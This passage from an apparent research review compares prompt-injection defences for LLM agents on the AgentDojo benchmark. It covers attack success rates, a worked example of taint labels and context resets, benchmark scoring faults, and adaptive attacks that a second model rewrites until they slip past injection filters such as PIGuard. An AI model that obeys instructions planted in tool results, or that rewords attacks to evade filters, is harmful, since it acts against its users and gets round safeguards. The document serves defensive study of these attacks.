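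These are also the tasks that attackers exploit most easily. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user lets outside text decide what the agent does. In the most open group, the user names no action and asks the agent, for example, to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. AgentDojo's standard attack on an unprotected GPT-4o mini agent succeeded in 87.5% of cases in this group, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% in the two more specific groups.

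### One session of 20 calls

AgentDojo's tasks are too short to show how lost tasks and human approvals add up, but we can work out an example by hand. Suppose an agent makes 20 tool calls in one session. Calls 3 and 17 read untrusted text. Call 5 takes an argument from the first text, and call 20 takes one from the second. Calls 2, 5, 10, 15 and 20 are consequential. The policy is the full trusted-action check, which covers both the choice of tool and its arguments.

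A call is exposed if the check would block it, supposing that its tool were consequential. With a session-wide label, an untrusted read at call *r* in a session of *N* calls exposes every later call, which is *N* − *r* of them. Here that is 20 − 3 = 17, and the second read adds nothing. If the program resets the context after call *s*, between the two reads, the number falls to

(*s* − *r*₁) + (*N* − *r*₂).

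With a reset after call 5, this is (5 − 3) + (20 − 17) = 5.

| Approach | Exposed calls | Number exposed | Decisions by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels, approval of every consequential call | all | 20 | 5 |
| Session-wide label | 4–20 | 17 | 4 |
| The same, with a reset after call 5 | 4, 5, 18–20 | 5 | 2 |
| The same, with a model-written summary of the whole context after call 5 | 4–20 | 17 | 4 |
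| CaMeL, or FIDES if it inspects neither text | 5, 20 | 2 | 2 |
| FIDES, if it inspects only the second text | 5, 18–20 | 4 | 2 |
| FIDES, if it inspects the first text | 4–20 | 17 | 4 |
| Estimated influence, if the estimates are right | 5, 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Isolated branches that return fields the policy treats as trusted | none | 0 | 0 |
| Endorsement of both texts before the agent reads them | none | 0 | 2 |

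Several approaches require a person to approve calls 5 and 20. Those calls use untrusted text, so the person has some reason to review them. The session-wide label also requires approval for calls 10 and 15, which are unrelated to either piece of untrusted text.

The approaches in the two rows without exposed calls give the least protection when the agent acts. If the first text contains a false account number, a trusted field or an endorsement lets that number reach call 5. Costa and colleagues' lenient policy, which ignores call arguments, would also let FIDES make both calls without asking for approval.

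The reset is less reliable than the table implies, because it helps only if the agent no longer needs anything from its first five calls or can get it back from a trusted source. The number of exposed calls also depends on the order of the work. If the agent could delay the first read until call 16, a session-wide label would expose only four calls even without a reset.

### What AgentDojo cannot show

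AgentDojo tasks average three steps, according to *AgentDyn* (2026), which introduces a benchmark with longer tasks. Tasks that short leave few later calls for a label to restrict or a reset to save. Each task also starts with an empty context and its own fixed data, so contamination never carries over from one request to the next unless researchers join or split the tasks, as Girrens and Wang did to test SPA. AgentDojo therefore probably understates both the harm that a session-wide label does in a long session and the benefit of ending contamination.

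The labels in these tests also make tasks easier to complete. AgentDojo doesn't supply any, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks uses it, and as trusted otherwise. A company doesn't know which fields future attacks will use, so it would have to treat more data as untrusted, and its agent would complete fewer tasks.

Scoring errors can make completion rates too low or too high. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found tasks in which the attack overwrites the bill that the user wants to pay, so no agent could succeed. In another task, the agent has to send someone a summary, and the scorer requires exactly one new message in that person's inbox, so an agent that sends two fails even if one is right. After the researchers corrected such faults, an unprotected GPT-4o agent's completion rate under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%. Costa and colleagues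 saw the opposite error when a planner with no access to untrusted text got credit for guesses. In one task, it had to find the price of a New Year's gift and picked the only transaction dated 1 January.

In about a fifth of AgentDojo's tasks, 20 in all, the agent must decide what to do from what it reads, so Wang and colleagues' complaint that benchmarks overlook such tasks is only partly true of it. But these tasks matter more in real work than that share suggests, and Wang and colleagues judge that 34 of the 41 defences they surveyed can't handle them.

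AgentDojo's standard attacks have become a weak test of defences. Ma and colleagues found that they succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so even a useless defence would look secure with that model. They therefore had another model rewrite each attack over six rounds, using only the success rates of previous versions. This raised the success rate against GPT-4o mini protected by PIGuard, a filter that detects injections, from 0% to 28.0%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested their own defence, which rewrites tool results. It stopped every standard AgentDojo attack, and the agent completed 74.1% of tasks, far more than CaMeL's published figure. But attacks adapted to the defence succeeded 30% of the time in the Slack suite.

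Comparisons on old attacks favour low-overhead filters over labels. However, an attacker can reword a message until a filter accepts it, while rewording doesn't affect labels because they record where the message came from. Labels still depend on correct policies, and an attacker can influence whatever those policies allow.

The newer tests also suggest that a defence can track origins without losing as many completed tasks as CaMeL does. Ma and colleagues included ROPE, a defence several of them had developed, which allows a sensitive argument only if its value can be traced to the user. On the models in their main results, ROPE lowered the task completion rate by at most 7 percentage points, and attacks succeeded no more than 11% of the time in any group of tasks, even after the rewriting. Kravchenko and colleagues report that APPA also completed most tasks on other benchmarks without a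 successful attack. In both cases, the developers tested their own system. Other designs still lose many tasks or require many approvals, as the results for SPA and RTBAS showed.
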